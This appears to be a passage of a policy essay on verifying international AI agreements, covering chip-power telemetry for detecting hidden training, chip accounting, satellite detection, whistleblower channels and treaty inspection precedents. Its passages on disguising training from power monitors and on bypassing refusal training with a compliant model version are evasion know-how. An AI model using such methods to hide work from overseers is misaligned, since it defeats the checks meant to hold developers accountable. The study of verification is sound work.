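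In principle, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted facility. The operator would prove that it had run a particular model correctly without revealing the weights. But *DiFR* cites a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. For a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, another system would need about 23 days to prepare and 18 more to produce the proof.

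### Experiments on chip activity and power

Re-running samples cannot reveal unrecorded work, so several experiments in 2026 looked for signs of it in the chips. Most tested whether a chip was training a model.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. These readings do not expose the model or its data, and collecting them does not slow the chip. Using detailed performance counters instead adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. But the operator's own equipment supplies the readings, so the overseer needs a way to stop the operator from altering them.

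Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip. The overseer would own the probe, but would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and tried four ways of disguising training. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a party might lose much of what it hoped to gain by hiding it.

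A data centre would be easier to monitor with one power meter for the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their method tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. Only one of eight ways of disguising training worked well against the method. In small-scale tests, an operator using that disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well.

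Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's current during declared work and flagged anything that differed, rather than learning what training looks like. The table gives the main results.

| Experiment | Equipment | Detection | False alarms or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy overall; 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised cases | 3.06% of non-training work flagged |
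| Gargiulo and Kulp | External probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy; for the hardest disguise, 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip, with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training runs | 1% false alarms; no measurements from a real site |
| Kimpson | External probe on one H200 | All 188 hidden training episodes, typically within 3 seconds | One alarm in 8.8 hours; one 168-million-parameter model |

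Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms at full scale. If an overseer used the built-in readings to classify 10,000 chips once a day, and all of them were running inference as declared, a 3.06% error rate would wrongly flag about 306 chips a day. The overseer could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more hidden training.

The first three methods have a more basic problem with internal deployments. Even if they worked correctly, they would label Kestrel's work "not training". They would help to verify a ban on training, or to show that a company had stopped fine-tuning a model, but they would not distinguish a forbidden research agent from a customer's chatbot.

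Kimpson's approach is more promising because it flags undeclared work rather than training. When he left one declared kind of inference (reading prompts) out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all of it, so it can distinguish some kinds of inference. But every AI job in the experiment used a model of the same size and design, so it is unclear whether Kestrel's inference would look different from Heron's. If the two models had similar designs, their power traces might be almost identical.

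The result of one alarm in 8.8 hours should also be interpreted with care. The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, and the alarm came during an idle period. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if all 1,500 of Heron's chips produced alarms at the same rate, the overseer would receive about 170 an hour. Results from a single chip therefore do not carry over easily to a data centre.

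The reference recordings are another weak point. When the detector used recordings from a single session, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If the recordings left out some declared work, the detector could raise constant alarms, which the overseer would notice, but if they included forbidden work, it could miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Kimpson therefore recommends that the overseer supervise the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly run known training jobs that resemble the declared work to confirm that the alarm still works.

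### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Compute accounting needs an estimate of the total work done, whatever its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how precise such an estimate could be if the overseer had a perfect power meter. Such estimates are difficult because the same calculation does not always use the same energy. On an A100 chip, one operation in a common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved.

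The overseer has to allow for an honest operator whose work happened to be expensive. If the declared work was in fact cheap, the difference could have powered something else. Suppose the declared work contains D operations that cost between a and b each, the energy used for everything else can vary by V, and a hidden operation costs at least c. Then

hidden operations ≤ ((b − a) × D + V) / c.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the chips have left. In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do in the declared number format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41% while keeping total energy at a level the overseer would have accepted.

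The limit falls to 34% if a trusted facility re-runs the declared work to measure its true energy use. If the overseer can also assume that the hidden work consists of language-model calculations like those the researchers measured, it falls to 7.1%, and a tighter estimate of idle power brings it to 5.9%. The assumption about language models is reasonable for internal deployment. The larger problem is that re-running helps only if the overseer also knows the chips' clock speed. Without that knowledge the limit stays near 100%, and nobody yet has a deployable way to check clock speed independently.

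If these percentages held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, the work of 5,900 chips could go undetected even in the best case, almost four times as many as Heron used. Power meters could therefore help show that a party was not diverting most of a large site to undeclared work, but a single internal deployment could be too small for them to detect.

### When the methods might be ready

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their abstract says "within a few years", also assuming serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no comparable estimate in their summary. They expect that parties could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until there has been substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, by contrast, need relatively little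 preparation.

Progress since then has been uneven. The software for re-running inference is furthest along. Karvonen and colleagues have released their method for vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models. Researchers have also published classifiers and power recordings that others can try to defeat. The gateway for recording a data centre's traffic is still a schematic design, and Nvidia has said only that a future generation of its products will extend Confidential Computing to more chips at once. As of December 2026, no states appear to have built a mutually trusted data centre.

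Developers could use part of the scheme without waiting for the rest. An embedded evaluator could pick some internal jobs and re-run them on the developer's own machines with the original seeds. The developer could interfere with the re-runs, so they would not satisfy a rival state, but they would expose mislabelled checkpoints and careless records.

An agreement could also require developers to start saving the seeds, inputs and outputs of internal jobs now, and to give the overseer hashes of these records. A trusted facility that opened in 2030 would need the records to check jobs from 2027 by re-running them.

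## Finding undeclared data centres and models

Every check on a declared data centre starts from a list that the party itself supplied. If Heron's owner runs a second model, Kestrel, in a building it left off the list, nobody will sample the jobs or meter the power there. It could also run Kestrel on a few chips in a listed building, where inspectors might see the servers every week without detecting it. To find an undeclared site, an overseer looks for chips, electricity use and buildings. At a declared site, the declared work explains all three, so the overseer needs records of what the chips did or information from someone who knows.

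| Source | Undeclared site | Undeclared model on a declared site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and custody records | Chips that a party bought but cannot produce | Nothing, if every chip is in its place |
| Power and construction data | Large steady loads and unexplained building work | Very little |
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Nothing |
| Inspections and building plans | Whether a suspect building holds AI chips | Extra rooms or chips, but not which model they run |
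| Financial records | Payments for chips, construction or rented computing | Very little |
| National intelligence | Location, suppliers and staff | Internal messages that mention the model |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Location, from people who built or maintain the site | The model's name, users and purpose |

### Accounting for chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and several small sites can work together as one large one. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and set up cameras to check that none were removed.

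Inspectors need to track new chips from the factory onwards. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the special memory these chips need. If inspectors could track every new chip, the parties would have to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement began.

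The accounting itself is a subtraction. Suppose a company bought 100,000 chips, has retired 4,000, and shows inspectors 94,500:

missing chips = 100,000 − 4,000 − 94,500 = 1,500.

That is enough to run Heron, but it is only 1.5% of what the company bought, so the company could blame careless records. Inspectors would therefore want serial numbers for the retired chips, and preferably the chips themselves.

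Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates chip smuggling to China, cites a report that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 were diverted. A gap between imports and inventory gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, but they still have to find the chips.

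Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations covered the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists had noticed, which Epoch AI put at between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. Epoch AI combined the estimate based on these allegations with a separate one based on resellers inside China.

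This is the closest thing to a real test of chip accounting, and the result is discouraging. But the buyers were in China, which had not agreed to the controls and where reselling the chips is legal. If China joined an agreement, it would have to open its side of the trade to inspection.

Servers in known places can also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within about 300 km of the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, suggests that American officials could make periodic location checks a condition of importing chips. This would help against smuggling between countries, but someone could move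 a chip to an undeclared building across town and it would still pass. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, US authorities have also hidden trackers in chip shipments, but only in some that were already under investigation.

The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) used purchase records from the Chinese government to find that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, inside much larger contracts. A secret project would presumably not publish its contracts, but its bank would still see the payments. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, suggests adapting anti-money-laundering checks to find undeclared data centres. In the largest smuggling case in Epoch AI's data, about 80,000 chips cost $2.5 billion, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 1,500 chips would cost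 about $47 million. A bank might question such a payment from a new shell company but would hardly notice it from a developer that spends billions on computing.

Knowing who owns a chip is also much easier than knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but had identified facilities housing only 15% of them, partly because it looked only for large ones. They expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is less reliable for an agreement among developers, because a party could hide chips it is known to own.

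### What outsiders can see

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of power and must remove the same amount of heat. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

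Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that satellites can find most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. They rely on one open study, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. If a party conceals a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice, though Koopmanschap and Barten think sites near the top of that range would be hard to hide. Heron, with 1,500 chips drawing about 1.5 megawatts, is well below that range.

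Electricity records narrow the search but do not show which sites run AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. Infrared images have the same weakness, because waste heat looks the same whatever the chips are calculating.

Data centres are harder to hide during construction than during operation. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites would be much more likely to detect even a seabed site during construction or maintenance. Overseers should therefore start watching before an agreement takes effect, because a party planning to cheat would be building then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite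 images as an independent check on company disclosures and permits. Public sources alone leave out a great deal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems and estimates that these are only 10–20% of the total.

An inspector can usually find out whether a suspected building is an undeclared data centre by going inside. Building plans help, because power and cooling have to match the number of chips. If a hall supposedly holds 1,500 chips but has wiring for 15 megawatts, it could hold about ten times as many. Inspectors can use the same comparison to detect extra chips at a declared site.

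Some proposals would require monitoring sites far too small for satellites to find reliably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI. Koopmanschap and Barten list its monitoring threshold as 16 H100 chips, which is 625 times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably find. Better algorithms and chips will also let smaller sites do more, and developers can increasingly spread work over several of them. An agreement with a very low threshold therefore has to depend on chip records and information from people.

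### How large a hidden project could be

The most detailed recent estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its July 2026 scenario, *Plan A*, the United States and China jointly regulate AI and audit each other's data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives the team's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. The co-author thinks an American project could probably hide a similar amount, though the team studied that case less closely.

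A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the range as 0.1% to 1.4%, with 80% confidence. The estimate assumes China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and the United States carries out the plan's policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The post itself says team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, the two countries track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. That 1.5% is three times the median and close to the top of the quoted range, so it may be a deliberately cautious version of the same estimate.

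Shares need converting into numbers of chips, because the world's stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, so the total was about 22 million. The *Plan A* median of 0.5% would have been 110,000 at that date. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million, which implies a world total of about 300 million by the time of the deal. Epoch AI's 3% is six times the *Plan A* median share, which suggests how much the forecasters expect joint policing of the chip trade to achieve.

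There are far fewer estimates of how soon anyone would find such a project. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a hidden project with 1.5% of computing power would need more than a decade to produce a runaway improvement in AI and gain a decisive advantage. An overseer with only a 10% chance of finding the project in any year would have a 65% chance of finding it over ten years. The co-author is more worried, and puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20%. He thinks the deal itself is more likely to fail, citing a colleague's estimate of a 50% chance that it breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

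These forecasts are little reassurance about internal deployment, because they concern a state that tries to build superintelligence in secret from a small base, whereas a developer that already has an excellent model only needs to run it. Heron's 1,500 chips would be about 0.007% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and four months of hidden use could be enough to gain weeks or months on a rival. If an overseer has a 10% chance a year of finding the deployment, it has a 3% chance of finding it within those four months.

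### Combining the sources

Several weak sources can make a fairly strong search. Suppose that within a year chip records would reveal an undeclared site with probability 0.2, satellite images with probability 0.3 and staff with probability 0.25. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75) = 0.58, or 58%.

If that chance stayed the same every year, the overseer would find half of all such sites within about ten months and 82% within two years.

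In practice the sources tend to fail together. A state that can keep a project out of customs records can probably also choose a discreet site and loyal staff. If half of all undeclared sites are so well hidden that no source works, each source must be twice as good on the other half to keep the same average, with detection probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Together the sources then find 88% of the badly hidden sites and none of the well-hidden ones, which belong to the most capable cheats. That is 44% overall, compared with 58% if the sources were independent. In the worst case, the other two sources reveal only sites that satellites also find, and the combined figure is the satellites' 30%.

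False alarms add up across sources. If an overseer screens 10,000 buildings that contain no undeclared data centre, and each source independently flags 1% of them by mistake, about 297 will have at least one flag. Requiring two flags cuts this to about three, but it also cuts the chance of finding a real site from 58% to 16%. It makes more sense for the overseer to follow up a single flag with a simple check, such as requesting the building's electricity bills, and to inspect only if the case still looks suspicious.

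### Why people matter most for a hidden model

If Kestrel, an undeclared model, runs in a declared data centre under Heron's name, chip counts and satellite images will not reveal it. Re-running samples might expose the false label, but only if the company records Kestrel's jobs. Power meters can also fail to detect a small deployment, because its power use can fall within their margin of error. The people who set Kestrel up or read its output could still reveal it.

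If n people know about the model and each has an independent chance r of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them will is 98% for 200 people but only 22% for 12. The real figure for the small group is probably lower, since a company that restricts a secret to 12 people will choose those it trusts. AI agents also make small groups more practical, as in the power-grab scenario.

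The two main surveys of verification disagree about whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart think these methods are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues doubt that they would work reliably for small deployments. That doubt seems justified, but people remain the best source available for finding undeclared data centres and models.

In an interview programme, the overseer would choose which staff to interview and speak to them separately. Specific questions work better than general ones. An engineer can easily deny knowing of any violation, but if two colleagues give different names for the model that reviewed their code last week, the overseer can check the logs. If 12 of a company's 2,000 employees know about Kestrel, interviewing 100 at random gives a 46% chance of reaching at least one of them. That person might lie, and Baker and colleagues warn that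 better lie detectors, if anyone develops them, could be abused.

Routine interviews also protect people who want to talk. If the overseer sees 100 employees every quarter, the company cannot easily tell which of them mentioned Kestrel. A whistleblower has to come forward unprompted, which has looked riskier since the October dismissals at OpenAI.

Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of designing AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think a few years of research could probably achieve this for current systems. Such refusals would make agents less convenient to use for violations, but a company could get around them by using a version trained to comply with any request.

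### What whistleblower laws cover

Suppose an engineer in California wants to report that Kestrel is missing from her company's declaration. Even if SB 53's narrow whistleblower protection covers her job, it may not cover her report, because omitting Kestrel from a list required only by an international agreement does not necessarily violate SB 53. The law also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting internally, which helps if managers don't know about a problem but not if they caused it.

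European whistleblower protection is broader. The EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act, and the directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. But the directive too has limits, since it protects only reports about breaches of EU law and leaves national security to the member states.

An agreement between states would therefore have to make it lawful in every member country to report a breach. Legal protection should extend to the staff of builders, chip suppliers and cloud companies, who may be the only outsiders to see an undeclared site. Reports should go straight to the shared overseer, since telling a government about a project it ordered would only warn it. States would also have to exempt these reports from their laws on trade secrets and espionage.

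That last condition is the hardest for a state to accept, because it looks like permission to spy. Baker and colleagues favour whistleblowing that is narrow and not public. An agreement could, for instance, protect reports about an undeclared model's existence, location and users, but not reports that explain how it works. They also discuss protecting whistleblowers from state suppression. A legal promise does little to protect someone whose own government is running the project, so other parties might have to offer that person and their family somewhere safe to live.

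### False and planted reports

Some reports will be wrong. An engineer may mistake a renamed checkpoint for a new model, and an employee with a grudge may report one that doesn't exist. A rival could submit a false report to get inspectors into a competitor's laboratory. A party that is cheating could send false reports about itself so that the overseer wastes its inspections and stops trusting the reporting channel.

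The arithmetic is unforgiving when cheating is rare. Suppose 5% of parties are hiding a model. In a given year, a report arrives about 40% of those that are hiding one and about 4% of those that are not. The chance that a reported party is really hiding a model is

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.34.

So about two in three reports would be false. But the 34% chance that a report is true is still above the 25% level of suspicion at which a worried party left the agreement in the earlier example. A leaked report could therefore do as much damage as a real violation, which is a good reason to keep reports confidential until the overseer has checked them.

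A second, independent report with the same reliability would raise the probability to 84%, but one intelligence agency can easily invent two witnesses. Checkable details are more useful than extra reports. If a whistleblower names a job, a date and a group of chips, the overseer can ask the company for the record of that job and compare it with the hash the overseer received at the time. A rival would need good access to the company's systems to fake such a report.

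Rewards would bring in more reports, both true and false, so an overseer could pay only after confirming a report. An agreement should penalise only people who knowingly report false information, as the EU directive on whistleblowers does, because an engineer who could be fined for an honest mistake about a checkpoint will probably say nothing.

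## Refused access, suspected breaches and the responses to them

Once a whistleblower has named Kestrel, the overseer will want to examine the model, and the company may refuse. An honest company might also refuse in order to protect its research, so the other parties have to decide what a refusal means and how to respond. States have faced this problem for decades with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic compared AI with nuclear arms control in June 2026, when it called for a verifiable way to pause development. Channels TV reports that Anthropic expected AI to be the harder case because training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The older treaties are still useful because they show what states did when inspectors asked to see something hidden.

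### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In practice, inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq declared, at the locations Iraq gave. They visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in order.

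After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had done some of the work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspections had never covered. Iraq obstructed the search. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. In September Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to return documents about the weapons programme.

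The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare much more, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can usually ask for access on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take samples at places the state never declared. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but a state can decline, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

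An evaluator whose contract covers only Heron is in a similar position to the inspectors at Tuwaitha before 1991. The two-hour rule would be worth copying because it lets inspectors follow up a suspicion before they leave the site. The comparison fails for physical evidence. Uranium particles can stay on a wall for years, so a swab may expose work that ended long ago. But if a company deletes Kestrel's weights and logs, an inspector who arrives the next day may find only ordinary chips.

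### North Korea's refusal

North Korea's inspection agreement came into force in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several operations, which meant there was probably more plutonium, and American satellite images showed two sites that looked like stores for the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA used its existing right to request a "special inspection" of undeclared places. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

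The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it was due to take effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal put off the disputed special inspection for years, and inspectors never carried it out. The deal collapsed after 2002, North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

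The IAEA had a legal right to ask for access, good evidence and a formal finding of breach, but North Korea still did better by refusing than it would have by opening the sites. Bargaining after the refusal did produce a freeze that stopped plutonium production at North Korea's known reactor for about eight years, which insisting on access had not achieved.

A developer is easier to compel than a state, because a court in its own country can order it to open its records. But if the United States or China refused access, it could veto any Security Council penalty. Delay would also do more harm with AI. The 1994 deal between North Korea and the United States came 20 months after the request for access. A party whose hidden model made research 1.5 times as fast would gain a ten-month lead in that time.

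### Challenge inspection and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives the strongest formal right of access of any of these treaties. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. To discourage malicious requests, the treaty's executive council can block one within 12 hours if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so.

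The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land. It can then dispute the boundary of the area they want to see, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Meanwhile, it has to record every vehicle that leaves the area. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which protects secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by limiting what inspectors see. The host can remove sensitive papers and cover equipment. It can let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of searching all of them, and restrict chemical analysis to testing whether a listed substance is present. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

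Most of this transfers well to AI. A test could report only whether an unlisted model is above the agreement's size threshold, much as inspectors check whether a listed chemical is present. Inspectors could also choose job records at random, as they do rooms. But the convention also lets the host log off its computers, which would defeat an inspection of a data centre.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The right to request one may have deterred violations, or governments may have been unwilling to start a public dispute that could end with inspectors finding nothing. Syria is evidence for the second explanation. After it joined the convention in 2013, officials spent years questioning gaps in its declaration, but no member demanded a challenge inspection, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights instead. An AI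 agreement should therefore make access requests routine enough that making one does not amount to an accusation. It would help if the overseer, and not only rival parties, could make these requests.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

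In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it, and many outside scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and agreed with Britain and the United States on visits, but these ended within a few years without foreign inspectors seeing the main military laboratories.

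Of the four cases, the biological weapons case is closest to AI in the kind of work involved. The same laboratories can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same chips can serve customers or train a successor model. In both fields a small facility can matter, and an insider may be the best source. Biopreparat kept its secret for more than a decade even though it employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom might have talked. A hidden model might need only a dozen people, which would leave far fewer who could reveal it.

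States later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Negotiators never resolved the objection about secrets, which AI developers now raise too.

### Terms for access to an unlisted model

The table sets the terms of the two treaties beside terms that an AI agreement might use.

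| Term | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Possible term for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The IAEA | Any member state | The overseer, or a party through it |
| Notice | Usually 24 hours, sometimes two | At least 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | None for preserving records; 24 hours for access |
| Ways to stop a request | None, though the state may first explain | Three-quarters of the council | The same majority, without the accused party or its accuser |
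| Protection of secrets | Managed access | Managed access | Fixed list of permitted redactions |
| If the party refuses | The board can report it to the Security Council | Members can suspend its rights and inform the UN | Automatic penalties after five days |

The most important change is to require companies to preserve evidence before inspectors can see it. An inspector needs a day or more to travel, but a company can delete a log in seconds. The overseer should therefore be able to send a preservation notice that immediately forbids the company to delete or alter model weights, job records and access logs. The agreement also has to set a minimum retention period, because companies routinely delete old data. Without one, the overseer might not be able to tell routine deletion from deliberate destruction of evidence.

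An overseer should be able to request access to a model based on evidence, without having to name the model. An overseer that finds an unusual job record may not know the model's name, and the company could change it. The request could cover "whichever model ran this job on 10 September, and every model derived from it".

Redaction rules need the same precision. The company could hide source code, training data and the content of research results, but not the model's size, its dates, how much computing it used or the list of jobs it ran. If part of a job description was secret, a reviewer bound by confidentiality could read it and report only whether the job fell under a rule. This would still reveal something about the company's research.

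A neutral technical body should do the checking, without staff from the accusing party. It would first compare Kestrel with the declared checkpoints, because the most likely innocent explanation is that an engineer renamed one of them. If none matched, the body would estimate Kestrel's size and re-run some of its jobs. The IAEA lets a state reject individual inspectors, and an AI agreement could give the company the same right, provided the company could not keep rejecting inspectors until the deadline passed.

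The Chemical Weapons Convention allows roughly five days between a request and access. If Kestrel makes research 1.5 times as fast, a five-day delay gives a party that is cheating two and a half days of extra progress, which is tolerable. But the parties need to agree on the consequences of refusal in advance. Otherwise, the accused party would take part in negotiating the penalty after the five days and could drag out the talks, as North Korea did.

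### A draft treaty

The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 would go much further than these terms. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, move most AI chips into monitored facilities, and prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Parties would pass intelligence about suspected violations to a shared technical body, and the suspicions would be investigated through challenge inspections.

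The ban on large training runs would make many disputes simpler. A developer caught with an unlisted model trained on 3 × 10²⁶ calculations would have used 300 times the limit, and nobody would have to establish what the model was for. The limit would not stop a developer from running a model it had trained before the treaty. For that case the draft depends on its ban on research, under which purpose does matter.

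The draft also provides for "protective actions" to stop dangerous AI projects, including, as a last resort, force against the facilities. This addresses the weakness that North Korea exposed, since refusing access could leave a state worse off than granting it. It also makes mistakes far more dangerous. A government that might have its data centres bombed because of a false alarm would want a very high standard of proof, while the governments most worried about superintelligence might not want to wait for that much evidence.

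### How likely a breach is after an alarm

Suppose that 5% of parties are in breach at any time. A check raises an alarm for 80% of the parties in breach and, by mistake, for 10% of those that are complying. In 1,000 checks there are 50 breaches, which produce 40 alarms, and 950 honest parties, which produce 95. The chance that an alarm means a breach is

40 / (40 + 95) = 0.30, or 30%.

As with whistleblowers' reports, most alarms are false because breaches are rare. An agreement with six parties and quarterly checks would have about two false alarms a year, so the overseer needs a routine for handling them. A second, equally accurate check greatly changes the estimated probability that a breach occurred, provided its errors are independent of the first check's.

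| Results | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| One check, no alarm | 1% |
| One alarm | 30% |
| One alarm, then a clear second check | 9% |
| Two alarms | 77% |
| Three alarms | 96% |

It is hard to make a second check independent of the first. If a renamed checkpoint in the job logs set off a false alarm, a second check that reads the same logs will probably produce another. If half of all false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second check, two alarms indicate a breach only 38% of the time, little more often than one alarm does. The second check should use a different kind of evidence, for example re-running a sample of jobs after a suspicious log entry, or interviewing staff after a power reading.

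A refusal is also evidence of a breach, and its strength depends on the rules for access. Suppose that after an alarm, 60% of guilty parties refuse access, as do 20% of innocent parties who fear for their secrets. A refusal then raises the chance of a breach from 30% to 56%. If managed access protects secrets so well that only 5% of innocent parties refuse, a refusal raises it to 84%. Protecting secrets well therefore makes it harder for a guilty party to pass off its refusal as ordinary caution.

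### Matching the response to the evidence

A response is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. If p is the chance of a breach, B the benefit of responding to a real one and W the harm done to the agreement when the party is innocent, the parties should respond when

pB > (1 − p)W, or p > W/(W + B).

A mild response does little harm when it is mistaken, so weaker evidence can justify it. The values below are illustrative.

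| Response | B | W | Justified when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request the records of particular jobs | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Inspect under managed access | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Suspend the party's use of new models for research | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| End the agreement with that party | 50 | 450 | 90% |

On these numbers, a single alarm justifies an inspection but not a suspension. A second independent alarm, or a refusal after the first, would justify suspension. Ending the agreement would take three alarms. The overseer needs hardly any suspicion to request records, so it has good reason to make such requests routinely.

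The third response is the hardest to calibrate, because a suspension long enough to deter cheating would also harm an innocent party. The parties could limit that harm by making the suspension provisional. It would start automatically when the five days ran out and end as soon as the company granted access, so an innocent company could stop the penalty whenever it chose.

### Coordinated pausing

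The idea that developers should respond together goes back to Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper from GovAI. Their trigger is a dangerous capability rather than a breach of an agreement. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
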